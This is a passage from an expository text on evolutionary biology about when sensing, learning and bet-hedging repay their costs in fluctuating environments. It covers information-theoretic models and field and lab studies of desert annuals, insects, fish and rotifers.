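So far every seed has responded to the same rain. Suppose instead that each seed responds to the moisture in its own patch of soil, which indicates the season correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other patches. Each seed still has 0.193 nats of information, but the best policy is now for every seed to always follow its own cue, germinating if the soil is moist and staying dormant if it is dry.

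In a good year, 80% of the seeds germinate and the rest survive in the soil, so the lineage multiplies by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2, or 4.2. In a bad year, the 20% that germinate die and the lineage multiplies by 0.8. The long-term growth factor is the square root of 4.2 × 0.8, or 1.83 a year. The gain in growth rate over the uninformed lineage is ln(1.83/1.25), or 0.38 nats, about twice the mutual information between a seed's cue and the season.

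The difference comes from whether seeds get the wrong cue together or separately. When they share a cue, one wrong signal misleads the whole lineage in the same year, so a quarter of the seeds must stay dormant even after heavy rain. When the errors are separate, they average out in a large population, and about a fifth of the seeds get the wrong cue every year. Those seeds already act as a hedge, so the lineage doesn't need to hold back any others.

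In *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) traced Kelly's result to three assumptions: individuals inherit no information from their parents, they all perceive the same signal, and only those perfectly adapted to the environment survive. They showed that if individuals can perceive different signals, the value of information can exceed the mutual information between the environment and what one individual perceives, even where mistakes are fatal.

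In one of their examples, the rarer of two environments occurs 10% of the time. If each individual has its own sensor and the sensors err less than 10% of the time, every individual should act as though its sensor were perfect. If the sensors err more often, an individual whose sensor indicates the rare environment should adopt the matching phenotype only some of the time. If all individuals instead received the same signal and always acted on it, the first error would drive the population extinct.

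The gain still has an upper limit, which depends on the signal available to the whole population. Somebody who could inspect every patch of soil would know the season almost for certain, though no single seed has that much information. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) puts the limit at the mutual information between the selective pressure and the environmental cue, before any individual's sensor adds noise. For the soil patches, the limit is 0.69 nats, so a gain of 0.38 is well below it.

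Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, proved that signals sensed individually by each cell are on average worth at least as much as a shared signal of the same accuracy. They attribute the extra gain to selection. Cells that happen to receive correct signals leave more descendants, so the ancestors of the surviving cells received correct signals more often than cells in general. The extra gain is a measure of this bias. A shared signal can't produce the bias because every cell receives the same signal.

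The advantage holds on average but not in every history. Kobayashi and Sughiyama simulated cells in surroundings that were usually rich in one of two nutrients and occasionally poor in both. The signal identified the plentiful nutrient correctly 80% of the time. Across 100 simulated histories, individual sensing gave faster growth on average, but shared sensing did better in some of them because the shared signal happened to be right unusually often. The proof leaves out crowding and any effect of the cells on their surroundings, either of which could change the result in a real population.

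### Information from the past

So far, the seasons have also been independent of each other. If good years tend to follow good years, a lineage can gain from a record of the past, and a new cue is worth only what it adds to that record. Rivoire and Leibler show this for the case where mistakes are fatal. Every survivor's phenotype then matches last year's environment, so its offspring can inherit that information without sensing anything. If rain reflected only last year's conditions, it would help predict the season but be worth nothing to such a lineage, which already inherits the same information.

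The matching measure is *directed information*, which includes only what signals received so far reveal about the present environment beyond what past environments already reveal. *Stochastic and Information-thermodynamic Structures of Population Dynamics in Fluctuating Environment* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2017) shows that, for shared signals, directed information sets a tighter limit than mutual information. Mutual information between whole histories also includes what later signals would reveal about the present, which no organism can use in time.

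Law and Xue examined whether a seed's age could serve as a record of the past without a sensor. In their simulations, runs of good years averaged five years but varied widely, while runs of bad years usually lasted close to five. Seeds that germinated in a bad year left no offspring, so the ages of the remaining seeds were related to how long the bad spell had lasted. A lineage whose germination fraction varied with seed age grew faster than one with the best constant fraction. When the simulated years were independent of each other, age carried no information and the constant fraction was best.

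Law and Xue then varied how many age classes of seed the plant could distinguish. With one class, the plant was an ordinary bet-hedger. With two, it could distinguish only new seeds from dormant ones, which amounts to random switching between germination and dormancy. Growth rose with each further class but levelled off once the plant could distinguish more years of age than a bad spell usually lasted. The plant needed no sensor for this, because the cue was the age of its own seeds.

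## When does a sensor repay its cost?

A seed needs no sensor to track its age, but most organisms have to build their sensors and keep them running. A bacterium that detects a poison must make proteins to do so, which takes energy even when no poison is present. The sensor is worth having only if its information adds more growth than building and running it takes away.

In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler published a model in *Science* comparing microbes that sense their surroundings with microbes that switch between states at random. The model gives the largest reduction in growth rate that a sensor can cause while sensing still does better than random switching.

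### Three ways to lose growth

In the model, the surroundings change at random times between several environments. A spell is a stretch of constant conditions, and τ is the average length of a spell. In each environment one phenotype grows fastest, and in the simplest version all the others grow more slowly by the same amount, Δ. Suppose Δ is 1 per hour, the difference between cells that double every 42 minutes and cells that do not grow.

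Microbes with a sensor switch to the right phenotype at a rate *H* after the environment changes, so a cell takes 1/*H* hours on average to respond. The sensor always slows their growth by *c* per hour, even when the environment is stable. Microbes without a sensor switch phenotype at a rate *h*, whatever the environment.

A lineage that always had the right phenotype would grow at the top rate. Both strategies fall short of this rate, and we measure the loss in nats of growth per spell. Sensing reduces growth by *cτ*, the *sensing cost*. Random switching reduces it by *hτ*, the *diversity cost*, because some cells are always leaving the right phenotype for a wrong one.

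Both also incur a *delay cost* after each change, because all the sensing cells start with the wrong phenotype. They switch at rate *H*, and those that haven't switched yet fall behind at rate Δ. The lineage ends up as large as if a fraction *H*/(*H* + Δ) of it had been right from the start and the rest had left no descendants. The loss is the negative logarithm of that fraction, ln(1 + Δ/*H*). If *H* equals Δ, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69 nats.

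Random switchers rely on a minority that already has the right phenotype when conditions change. During a long spell without change, switching adds to this minority at rate *h* and its slower growth reduces its share at rate Δ, so the share settles at about *h*/Δ. After the change, this minority takes over. Cells that switch during the takeover leave about as many descendants as the original minority, so the effective fraction is 2*h*/Δ and the loss is ln(Δ/(2*h*)).

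### The best random switching rate

With two environments, random switchers therefore lose *hτ* + ln(Δ/2*h*) nats per spell. Faster switching raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate, *h* = 1/τ. If conditions last 100 hours on average, each cell should switch about once every 100 hours.

With more environments, the total rate of leaving a phenotype is still one over the average duration of the environment it suits. The best lineage divides that rate among the other phenotypes in proportion to how often each one's environment comes next. This is Kelly's proportional betting applied to changes of environment. Cells don't need to estimate these odds, because selection favours lineages whose heritable switching rates match them.

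Switching too often is worse than switching too rarely. When spells last 100 hours, a lineage that switches at the best rate for 10-hour spells loses an extra 6.7 nats per change, while one that switches at the best rate for 1,000-hour spells loses an extra 1.4.

### The highest affordable cost

At the best rate, the diversity cost is 1 nat per spell and the delay cost is ln(Δτ/2). Dividing the switching among several phenotypes leaves a smaller minority ready for each change, which adds a further loss *I*. This is the entropy of the next environment, given the present one. The sensing lineage loses *cτ* + ln(1 + Δ/*H*), so it grows faster when

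*c* < (1/τ) [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/*H*) + *I*].

The first two terms in the bracket and *I* are losses the sensor avoids. The subtracted term is the sensor's own delay. Dividing by τ converts the saving per spell into a cost per hour.

The table shows the formula's results with Δ and *H* both set to 1 per hour. With two environments, *I* is zero because each can only change to the other, even though the timing is unknown. With four equally likely environments, any of the other three may come next, so *I* is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

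| Environments | Average spell (hours) | Loss per spell without a sensor (nats) | Delay loss per spell with one (nats) | Highest affordable cost (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.61 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.71 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.91 | 0.69 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.01 | 0.69 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7.21 | 0.69 | 0.0065 |

A sensor that reduces a lineage's growth rate by 0.05 per hour is worth having if two environments alternate every 10 hours, but not if they alternate every 100. The sensor slows growth every hour and helps only when conditions change. Its benefit at each change grows only logarithmically with the time between changes. With four environments, the same sensor is worth having at 100 hours too, because lineages that switch at random must prepare for three possible changes, while the sensor identifies the one that has happened.

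A sensor is also less useful when cells respond slowly. If cells took ten hours to respond instead of one, the highest cost at which a sensor is still worthwhile, for two environments and 10-hour spells, would fall from 0.19 to 0.02.

### When conditions change quickly

The derivation assumes that each spell lasts long enough for the population to settle into a steady mix before the next change. *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (Blath, Hermann and Slowik, 2021) points out that the result depends on this condition. For one-hour spells the formula gives a cost of −0.39, which would mean that even a free sensor does harm. In the model itself, however, a free sensor with a one-hour response still speeds up growth when changes come at random about once an hour, so the approximation is not valid for spells this short.

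The population must also be large. With two environments and 100-hour spells, only about 1% of the cells are ready for the next change, so a colony of fifty would often have none. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues find that when numbers are limited, the risk of extinction favours strategies that are safer than the fastest-growing one.

*Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* compares strategies that don't use sensors. The best one depends on how long conditions last relative to a generation. When each generation's environment is independent of the last, a good enough generalist beats any mixture of specialists. When conditions last for many generations, switching between specialists is always best, even if selection is weak, and even such a generalist almost disappears from the best strategy. The best strategy shifts from one to the other when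 conditions last for roughly one generation.

Yang and colleagues similarly find that the best switching rates equal the environment's own rates only when growth is fast compared with environmental change.

Fast-changing environments pose a different problem because a sensor's information goes out of date. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) models organisms that sense the present environment but whose offspring live in the next one. If successive environments are independent, sensing adds nothing, however accurate it is. In a worked example, conditions switch between two environments with probability *q* each generation. Up to *q* = 2/7, all offspring should have the phenotype that suits present conditions. Between 2/7 and 5/7, the best strategy is a mixture of both phenotypes, and from 5/7 upwards all offspring should have the phenotype that suits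 the other environment.

Blath and colleagues study the same reversal in microbes that can be active or dormant. Their responsive strategy produces active offspring in healthy conditions and dormant ones in harsh conditions, and their anticipatory strategy does the opposite. According to their formulas, if both environments are equally likely to change and both strategies have the same resources, the responsive strategy grows faster when the environment changes in fewer than half of generations, and the anticipatory strategy grows faster when changes are more frequent than that.

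Ordinary sensing is therefore worthwhile when conditions change often enough to justify maintaining the sensor but last longer than the response takes. *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* states the second limit in general terms: a population grows faster without feedback when the environment's correlations fade before the feedback arrives.

### Speed and predictability together

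The sensor in Kussell and Leibler's model is costly and slow, but never wrong. Botero and colleagues varied both how reliable the cue is and how fast the environment changes. In their simulations, the temperature follows a smooth cycle, and each organism lives for five time steps. An organism's fitness depends on how closely its insulation matches the temperature over its life. The fixed cost of plasticity is 2% of the highest possible fitness, and each readjustment costs 1%. For every combination of speed and predictability, they ran 100 populations of 5,000 individuals for 50,000 generations.

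The results form a map with fairly sharp boundaries:

| | Reliable cue | Unreliable cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change (a cycle lasts a generation or a few) | Plasticity, with readjustment during life | Hedging |
| Slow change (a cycle lasts many generations) | Plasticity, fixed during development | Genetic tracking |

Hedging takes two forms here. When every individual lives through a whole cycle, the population evolves a single intermediate level of insulation, which makes every individual a generalist. When a cycle lasts about three generations, each individual experiences only part of it, and the population evolves genotypes that randomly produce some heavily insulated offspring and some lightly insulated ones.

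Plasticity evolves only above a certain predictability, and doubling either of its costs raises that boundary, so a sensor with higher costs needs a more reliable cue. With one cycle per generation and the standard costs, the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Botero and colleagues took populations that had evolved plasticity at a predictability of 0.3 and lowered it to 0.2. The populations began to shrink at once because the organisms kept responding to a cue that was no longer reliable enough, and they usually died out before the necessary mutations arose.

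When the environment changes slowly, Kussell and Leibler predict random switching, while Botero and colleagues find genetic tracking. The results differ because offspring inherit different things in the two models. In Kussell and Leibler's model, a cell passes on its current phenotype, so a successful minority can multiply and take over. In Botero's model, each individual's form is drawn afresh from two at birth, with odds fixed by its genes, so a successful form can spread only through genetic change. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies* shows that very rare switching between inherited phenotypes is mathematically equivalent to rare mutation under strong selection. Slow random switching and genetic tracking are therefore much the same process.

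Parents can also pass cues to their offspring. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (Kronholm, 2022) extended Botero's model so that parents could mark their offspring's genes according to a cue the parents had received. This ability evolved when the cue was reliable, the marking reduced fitness only slightly, and the environment changed at an intermediate rate, slowly enough that the parents' information still applied to their offspring. Even then, the benefit was always smaller than that of the offspring's own plasticity.

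*The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025) reports that organisms often evolve the ability to undo a change of form even when their environment stays the same throughout their lives, which seems to contradict Botero's map. Botero's organisms form a complete phenotype in one step from a single cue. In the 2025 model, organisms start life unsure which environment they are in, receive a cue in each period and build their phenotype a piece at a time, so later cues can show that the early pieces were a mistake. Undoing those pieces takes time but has no other penalty. If the organisms start with a good idea of the likely environment, reversal is most common when cues are right 75% of the time. At 55% they mostly ignore the cues, and at 95% they seldom need to correct anything.

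When switching phenotypes interrupts growth, it can also be best to ignore small changes in the environment. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* (Friedman, McCarthy and Rachinskii, 2014) models the environment as a quantity that drifts at random around the point where two phenotypes grow equally well. After switching, a cell stops growing for a while. If this pause is negligible and cells can switch quickly, they should switch as soon as the other phenotype becomes the better one. If the pause is longer, they should wait until conditions have moved some way past that point before switching in either direction. The advantage of waiting disappeared when the environment followed a regular wave, presumably because a regular wave keeps going after it passes the point, whereas a random drift may soon turn back.

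### Responding to unreliable signals

An organism with an unreliable signal may do best by combining sensing with random switching, which Kussell and Leibler treat as alternatives. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models microbes that can enter a protected state, in which they survive stress better but reproduce more slowly. One gene sets the probability of entering this state after a warning signal, and another sets the probability without one.

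How often cells should protect themselves, with or without a warning, depends on which mistakes the signal makes. If every stress comes with a warning but some warnings are false, no cell should protect itself without a warning, and only some should respond to one. If every warning is true but some stresses come without one, all cells should respond to warnings, and a few should protect themselves at other times. If the signal makes both kinds of error, only some cells should protect themselves, whether or not there is a warning. As the signal becomes less reliable, the best strategy shifts from responding to it towards switching at random.

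In one set of results, as the association between signal and stress fell from strong to none, the optimal lineage's rate of needless protection, averaged over all cells and time steps, rose from 11% to 28%. Its rate of being caught unprotected barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.9%. Being caught unprotected was nearly fatal in this example, so the lineage made up for the worse signal by protecting itself needlessly far more often.

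These probabilities also depend on how many cells share the same risk. When Arnoldini and colleagues divided the population between two patches with independent stresses, the strategy with the fastest growth used less protection of both kinds, because a single stress no longer hit every cell. But if each patch refilled separately after a stress, random protection rose, because a few survivors in an almost empty patch could leave many descendants.

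### When a worse sensor does better

A free cue can never reduce the best achievable growth, since an organism could always ignore it. In some models, though, selection favours less accurate sensors. In *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments*, Cheong, Tan and colleagues (2016) simulated organisms in two patches, one good and one bad. Each generation, the organisms sense which patch they are in and leave if it seems bad. The patches then swap conditions with probability *p* before the organisms reproduce. The sensors are right 60%, 65% or 70% of the time.

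If the patches swap more than half the time, better sensors put more organisms in the wrong place, so selection favors worse sensors. Average accuracy also fell when the swap probability *p* was between about 0.485 and 0.5, even though organisms with better sensors have the larger expected population in that range.

This happens because a lineage, like Kelly's gambler, can stake too much. Suppose a good patch adds 10% to the organisms in it and a bad patch removes 10%. A lineage with 70% accuracy has 70% of its members in the patch that was good and 30% in the other. It grows by 4% if the patches stay as they are and shrinks by 4% if they swap. With 60% accuracy, it grows or shrinks by 2%. A better sensor is therefore equivalent to a larger stake on the patches staying as they are. By Kelly's formula, the best stake is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the patches swap. At *p* = 0.485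 this is 3%, midway between the two lineages' stakes, and they grow equally fast. When *p* is closer to one half, 4% is too large a stake and the less accurate lineage grows faster, even though the more accurate one still has higher expected numbers.

The result depends on organisms always acting on their sensors. An organism that could respond only some of the time could combine a 70% sensor with the smaller stake. If the patches usually swapped, it could do better still by moving to the currently bad patch, as in the anticipatory strategy. The worse sensor's errors are useful only because they provide a hedge that the organisms can't produce any other way.

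In *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, Field and Bonsall (2017) reach their conclusion by subtracting an amount *c* from an individual's expected reproductive success each time it collects information. If nothing it could observe would lead to a better action, the information has no benefit and collecting it lowers expected reproductive success by *c*. Observing may not lead to a better action because only one action offers any chance of survival, because only one observation is possible at the moment, or because the animal can detect a danger but do nothing about it.

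They suggest that this could help to explain sleep. An animal that lies still while it is dangerous or pointless to move could, in principle, stay alert. But if conditions are steady enough that nothing it noticed would make it get up, staying alert has a cost and no benefit. This argument holds only if the animal is right that conditions are steady, since an animal that stops looking will not find out that a predator has arrived. It also assumes that the animal can turn its senses down, so that it bears their full cost only when the information might change what it does. Kussell and Leibler's microbes cannot do this, and their sensor costs *c* in every hour of every spell.

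## Do plants and animals sense and hedge where theory says they should?

Researchers at the Desert Laboratory in Tucson have kept records of the combseed and its neighbours since 1982. They visit their plots about a week after every autumn and winter rain, map each new seedling and follow it until it dies, counting any seeds it produces. Since the winter of 1989–90 they have also taken soil cores, usually in February, after the season's germination has finished and before new seeds fall. The cores show how many seeds stayed dormant, and the researchers combine this with the seedling count to calculate the fraction of seeds that germinated each year.

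### Dormancy and risk in desert annuals

If dormancy is a hedge, species whose seedlings' success varies more from year to year should germinate a smaller share of their seeds. Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested this with 22 years of records on ten species. He measured success as a seedling's chance of surviving to reproduce multiplied by the number of seeds a survivor leaves. The species with more variable success did germinate a smaller share of their seeds on average. Their success also tended to depend more on the season's rain.

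Venable calls this a definitive test. Few others have used such long records of success in the place where the organisms evolved, but ten species is a small sample, and they differ in more than germination. Gremer and colleagues report that species with high germination fractions tend to grow slowly and use water efficiently, which helps them cope with dry spells, while those with low fractions can grow fast when the soil is wet. A large reserve of dormant seeds may allow a species to grow in this risky way. Dormancy would then be partly a cause of variable success as well as a response to it.

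A stricter test is whether each species germinates the fraction of its seeds that theory predicts is best. Cohen's formula is too simple for this test because it ignores crowding. Desert seedlings compete with each other, so a seed's yield depends on how many others have germinated. In 2014, Gremer and Venable found that models with crowding predict the observed dormancy better than models without it.

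In 2016, Gremer and colleagues applied such a model to 12 species, using 32 years of data on seedlings and 25 years on dormant seeds. They looked for the evolutionarily stable strategy, the germination fraction that no rare alternative could outgrow. They started with one fraction, introduced a rare mutant with another, and simulated both over 1,500 years drawn at random from the real ones. If the mutant grew faster, its fraction replaced the first. They repeated this until no mutant grew faster.

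The best germination fraction was below 1 for all 12 species, so they should all hedge. The observed averages range from 9% in *Evax multicaulis*, a small plant in the daisy family, to 69% in *Erodium texanum*, a relative of the geraniums. The combseed averages 43%. Across species, the correlation between the predicted and observed fractions was 0.65.

The model ranks the species roughly correctly, but many of them germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds than is optimal in the model. Gremer and colleagues suggest that some years may lack the combination of warmth and moisture that germination needs, which the model doesn't account for. Thirty years may also be too short to include the worst droughts that these species have evolved to survive, or the plants' physiology may prevent them from reaching the optimal fraction. Uncertainty about how many dormant seeds survive doesn't help explain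 the gap, because adding it to the model would make dormancy even less beneficial.

### Responding to rain as well as hedging

These predictions are for a constant fraction, but the real fractions change from year to year. A partly predictable environment should favour plasticity and hedging together, though biologists have mostly studied them separately (Simons 2014). With the desert records, biologists can study both in the same seeds.

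In all 12 species, more seeds tended to germinate in years when seedlings went on to do well, and the relation was statistically significant in seven. Gremer and colleagues simulated a competition to test whether this variation helps. The common type germinated the species' long-term average fraction of its seeds every year. A rare mutant germinated the fraction that the researchers had recorded for each year. Another mutant had perfect foresight, germinating all its seeds when that would beat dormancy and none otherwise.

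The table gives the results for five species. The last two columns show the factor by which the rare mutant multiplied each year, on average, in competition with the constant type. A factor above 1 means the mutant would spread.

| Species | Average fraction germinating | Mutant with the recorded variation | Mutant with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pectocarya recurvata* (combseed) | 0.43 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
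| *Pectocarya heterocarpa* | 0.30 | 1.55 | 2.09 |
| *Monoptilon bellioides* | 0.67 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| *Evax multicaulis* | 0.09 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| *Erodium texanum* | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.60 |

For the combseed, the recorded variation adds ln 1.19, or about 0.18 nats a year, to growth. That is about a third of the 0.50 nats that perfect foresight would add. *Monoptilon* gets most of its possible gain and *Evax* almost none.

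In six of the 12 species, the variable type could invade a population of the constant type but not vice versa, as the theory of combined strategies predicts. In three others, including *Evax*, each type could invade the other. This may be due more to rarity than to good timing, because a rare type that germinates in different years from the others meets less competition.

The constant type won both contests in the remaining three species, the two *Erodium* species and the grass *Vulpia octoflora*. The result was most extreme in *Erodium texanum*, where the mutant with the recorded variation lost 86% of its numbers in an average year. This is odd, because its seeds also tended to germinate more in good years. Population growth multiplies from year to year, so a few years in which nearly all the seeds germinated and the seedlings failed may have cancelled the benefit of the other years.

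The same seeds also vary in when they germinate within a season. They germinate in bursts after separate rains, which may be weeks apart, and an early seedling has more time to grow but a greater risk of drought. In all 12 species, a mutant with the recorded variation in early germination could invade a population that always germinated the same share early. Perfect foresight about which burst would be better raised a mutant's yearly growth by 9% to 44%, much less than the 50% to 135% from perfect foresight about whether to germinate at all that year.

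### Which animals use a cue?

Comparisons between animal populations can test the other half of the theory, that sensing should evolve where conditions are uncertain and a cue provides information about them. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, describe a study of soapberry bugs by Carroll and Corneli. A male soapberry bug guards a female after mating, which keeps rivals away but takes time he could spend looking for another mate. Guarding is most beneficial when females are scarce.

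In Oklahoma, the climate makes the ratio of males to females vary unpredictably between generations, and males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, the ratio is more stable and males guard by a fixed amount. Florida males did not adjust even when researchers exposed them to varying ratios in the laboratory, so they lack the ability to adjust. This pattern fits the theory, although other differences between the two regions could also explain it.

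Some animals also seem to use the more informative of two cues. In the cichlid fish *Simochromis pleurospilus*, young and adults live in different habitats, so a mother's present food supply is a poor guide to what her young will find. Fawcett and Frankenhuis report that mothers instead adjust their investment in eggs to the food they had when they were young.

Cues from parents do not usually work this well. Fawcett and Frankenhuis cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found only limited evidence that offspring benefit when parents adjust them to the conditions the parents experience. They suggest that the environments of parents and offspring may often be too weakly related for this to help.

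### Fruit flies that evolve to learn

All the evidence so far comes from organisms whose evolutionary history nobody recorded. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) explain that this makes it hard to learn when learning evolves, because comparisons between species rely on many assumptions about past environments, which may be unknowable. Even present-day change is hard to identify and measure. Thirty years of rainfall records are unusual, but they cover only a tiny part of the combseed's evolutionary history.

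Experimental evolution avoids the difficulty because the researchers create the history themselves. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) did this with fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Learning is a form of sensing in which the cue is the animal's own earlier experience. A fly that finds one food bitter can later avoid laying eggs on it, when the bitterness is gone and only the flavour remains.

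A changing environment can favour learning, as biologists often say, but it can also make learning less useful. Learning helps more when the best choice changes from one generation to the next, because a fly could simply inherit a preference for a choice that was always best. It helps less when change makes a fly's experience a worse guide to its later choice. If experience has no bearing on that choice, learning is useless however often the best choice changes.

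A fly that learns which of two foods is better will choose correctly more often than a fly with a fixed preference only if its experience is more reliable than the best fixed guess. Suppose orange is the better food in 60% of generations, and a fly's experience identifies the better food 80% of the time. A fly that always chooses orange is right 60% of the time and a fly that learns is right 80% of the time, so learning is the better strategy if its drawbacks are small. If orange is the better food in 95% of generations, a fly with an inborn preference for orange chooses correctly more often than one that learns.

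Dunlap and Stephens let fly populations evolve under different combinations of two quantities, the reliability of experience and the stability of the best choice. Better learning evolved where experience was reliable and the best choice kept changing. Where the best choice was stable, the flies evolved an unlearned preference for it. This is the most direct test of when sensing is worthwhile, because the researchers set the theory's two quantities separately and observed what evolved. The studies of desert annuals and soapberry bugs show an association between environment and response, which another factor might have produced.

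In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, the results support the idea that how reliable an association has been over evolutionary time shapes how easily a species learns it. Selection can therefore act on which cues an animal attends to, as well as on how much it learns in general.

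Fruit flies could already learn before these experiments began. The results therefore show that selection strengthens or weakens an existing ability in the direction theory predicts, but not how easily a new sensor would evolve.

### Mixed results for hedging in animals

*Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* (Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues, 2021) looks for hedging in annual killifish, small fish that live in African and American pools that dry out every year. The adults die, but the eggs survive in the dried mud in a dormant state called diapause. A fish that hatches after the first rain may die if the pool dries again. Eggs from a single spawning can develop at very different speeds, and several biologists have suggested that this variation is a hedge.

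If so, species from places with less predictable rain should have more variable eggs. The researchers bred seven species in the laboratory and kept the eggs at 21, 23 and 25°C. They checked each embryo weekly for pigmented eyes, which appear after the main diapause. They measured unpredictability as the year-to-year variation in early rainy-season rainfall, relative to its average. The species differed considerably in how variable their eggs were, and in how temperature affected development. But egg variability was not clearly related to rainfall variability.

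This is weak evidence against a simple version of the theory. Of 2,567 eggs, 614 survived long enough to be useful, or about 29 for each species at each temperature, and estimating a spread takes more data than estimating an average. Six of the species came from places where the variation in rainfall was between 27% and 78% of its average, and the seventh came from a place where it was 258%, so that one species strongly influenced any trend. Rainfall may also be a poor measure of the risk to an egg, which depends on how long the pool holds water. Rowiński and colleagues suggest that other features of the habitats may matter, or that the relation may not be linear.

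A study of rotifers, which are microscopic animals, measured the risk more directly. The species *Brachionus plicatilis* lives in salt lakes in eastern Spain that dry up at irregular times. It multiplies by cloning while conditions are good and occasionally reproduces sexually, which produces dormant eggs that survive drought. A clone that starts sexual reproduction early secures some eggs but gives up further growth by cloning. Early sex should therefore be a conservative hedge against a growing season that ends without warning.

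In *Genomic signatures of local adaptation to the degree of environmental predictability*, Franch-Gras, Hahn and colleagues (2018) used 27 years of satellite images to work out how predictably each of nine lakes held water. Rotifers from the less predictable lakes were more inclined to reproduce sexually, as the theory predicts.

The team then looked for a genetic basis in 270 clones, 30 from each lake, at 4,543 variable points in the genome. Ten points were associated with both a clone's tendency to reproduce sexually and the predictability of its lake. A different method, which looked for direct links between genes and traits, found only one point associated with that tendency, and it was not one of the ten. It found none for the share of dormant eggs that hatch, another trait that theory expects to serve as a hedge. The difference between lakes looks adaptive, but the genes behind it are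 still uncertain.

Behaviour can vary in the same way as development. In *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) compared fruit flies from Finland, where the weather is changeable, with flies from Kenya, where it is steadier. They caught wild flies, raised the offspring on the same food and gave each one 40 choices between a lit and an unlit passage. Among 255 Finnish flies, the spread between individuals was about 1.65 times what chance would produce if all had the same preference. Among 256 Kenyan flies, it was about 1.3 times.

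The difference is in the predicted direction, but the researchers compared only two places and did not measure whether the variation helps flies survive. The Finnish flies may also have varied more because they were more genetically diverse. Maloney and colleagues ruled out this explanation for another behaviour, the tendency to turn left or right in a maze. They tested ten inbred lines and found that some varied much more than others, even though the flies within each line are almost genetically identical. Selection could therefore act on the amount of variation, although this doesn't show that it has.

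### How strong is the evidence for hedging?

Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*, reviewed more than 100 studies of possible hedging traits in organisms from 16 phyla (the main divisions within a kingdom). He sorted the evidence into six categories by strength and found most of it in the weaker ones. He thinks hedging is probably common because the traits are so widespread, but few researchers had measured whether a supposed hedge was an advantage in nature.

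Abley and colleagues list three conditions for showing convincingly that variable germination is a form of hedging. The amount of variation must have a genetic basis, be greater where the environment is less predictable, and increase fitness under natural conditions. Different plants meet different parts of this standard. *Lobelia inflata* fertilises itself, so its seeds are genetically almost identical, yet seeds from the first two fruits of one plant germinated over a span of 52 days in the same controlled conditions. This rules out genetic differences and cues as the source of the variation, but doesn't show whether the variation increases fitness.

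Abley and colleagues tested whether spreading germination over time helps thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) survive. They compared lines whose seeds germinate almost together with lines whose seeds germinate over a longer period, and heated them to 49°C for half an hour, which kills seedlings but not seeds. When the heat came five or eight days after sowing, more plants survived in the lines with spread-out germination, because some of their seeds had not yet germinated. Heat on the first day did little harm to either group. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but the researchers chose a stress that kills only seedlings.

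The desert annuals remain the best case, because decades of field records connect their dormancy to their success and the theory predicts a germination fraction for each species. The weakness in this evidence is that the researchers measured germination fractions for whole populations, which include many genotypes. Gremer and colleagues mention unpublished observations that seeds from individual plants vary in a consistent way.

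### When a cue stops being reliable

A cue is useful only as long as it reliably indicates the context. If it stops doing so, an organism may keep responding in the way that used to be best and do badly as a result. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*. Any system that relies on a cue can fail this way, including an AI model that misreads its surroundings.

Mayflies are a well-documented case. They live in water as larvae, then for a few hours or days as winged adults, when the females must find water for their eggs. They recognise water by the polarisation of the light it reflects. Light waves can vibrate in any direction across their path, but light reflected at a slant from smooth water vibrates mostly horizontally. Few other natural surfaces reflect light this way, so horizontal polarisation was an excellent cue while mayflies lived only among natural surfaces.

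Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998, *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*) watched mayflies near a stream in Hungary swarm and mate above a road and lay their eggs on it. They laid out test surfaces to find the cause. The insects were attracted to shiny black plastic, which polarises light horizontally as water does, but not to shiny white plastic or aluminium foil, even though these reflect more light. Dark, smooth asphalt can polarise light more strongly than the stream itself, so a mayfly that uses polarised light to find water may prefer the road, where its eggs dry out and die.

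How much a broken cue harms a lineage depends on how strongly the lineage responds to it. In the example of seeds that respond to October rain, the lineage that made the best use of an 80% accurate cue grew by a factor of 1.52 a year, compared with 1.25 without a cue. If the cue became less accurate while the odds of a good season and the lineage's response stayed the same, the lineage would do better to ignore the rain once accuracy fell below about 66%. At 50%, where rain carries no information, it would stop growing. If the relation reversed, so that rain was wrong 80% of the time, the lineage would shrink by a third every year, even though the cue would contain as much information as before.

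A lineage could recover by changing its response, but that requires feedback. A fruit fly that finds its food bitter can choose differently later the same day. A female mayfly gets no such feedback, because she dies before her eggs would have hatched. Only selection can change how mayflies respond, and it requires heritable differences in how they find water and enough survivors to pass those differences on. That change may come too late, as it usually did in the simulations by Botero and colleagues.

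## What have experiments with microbes shown?

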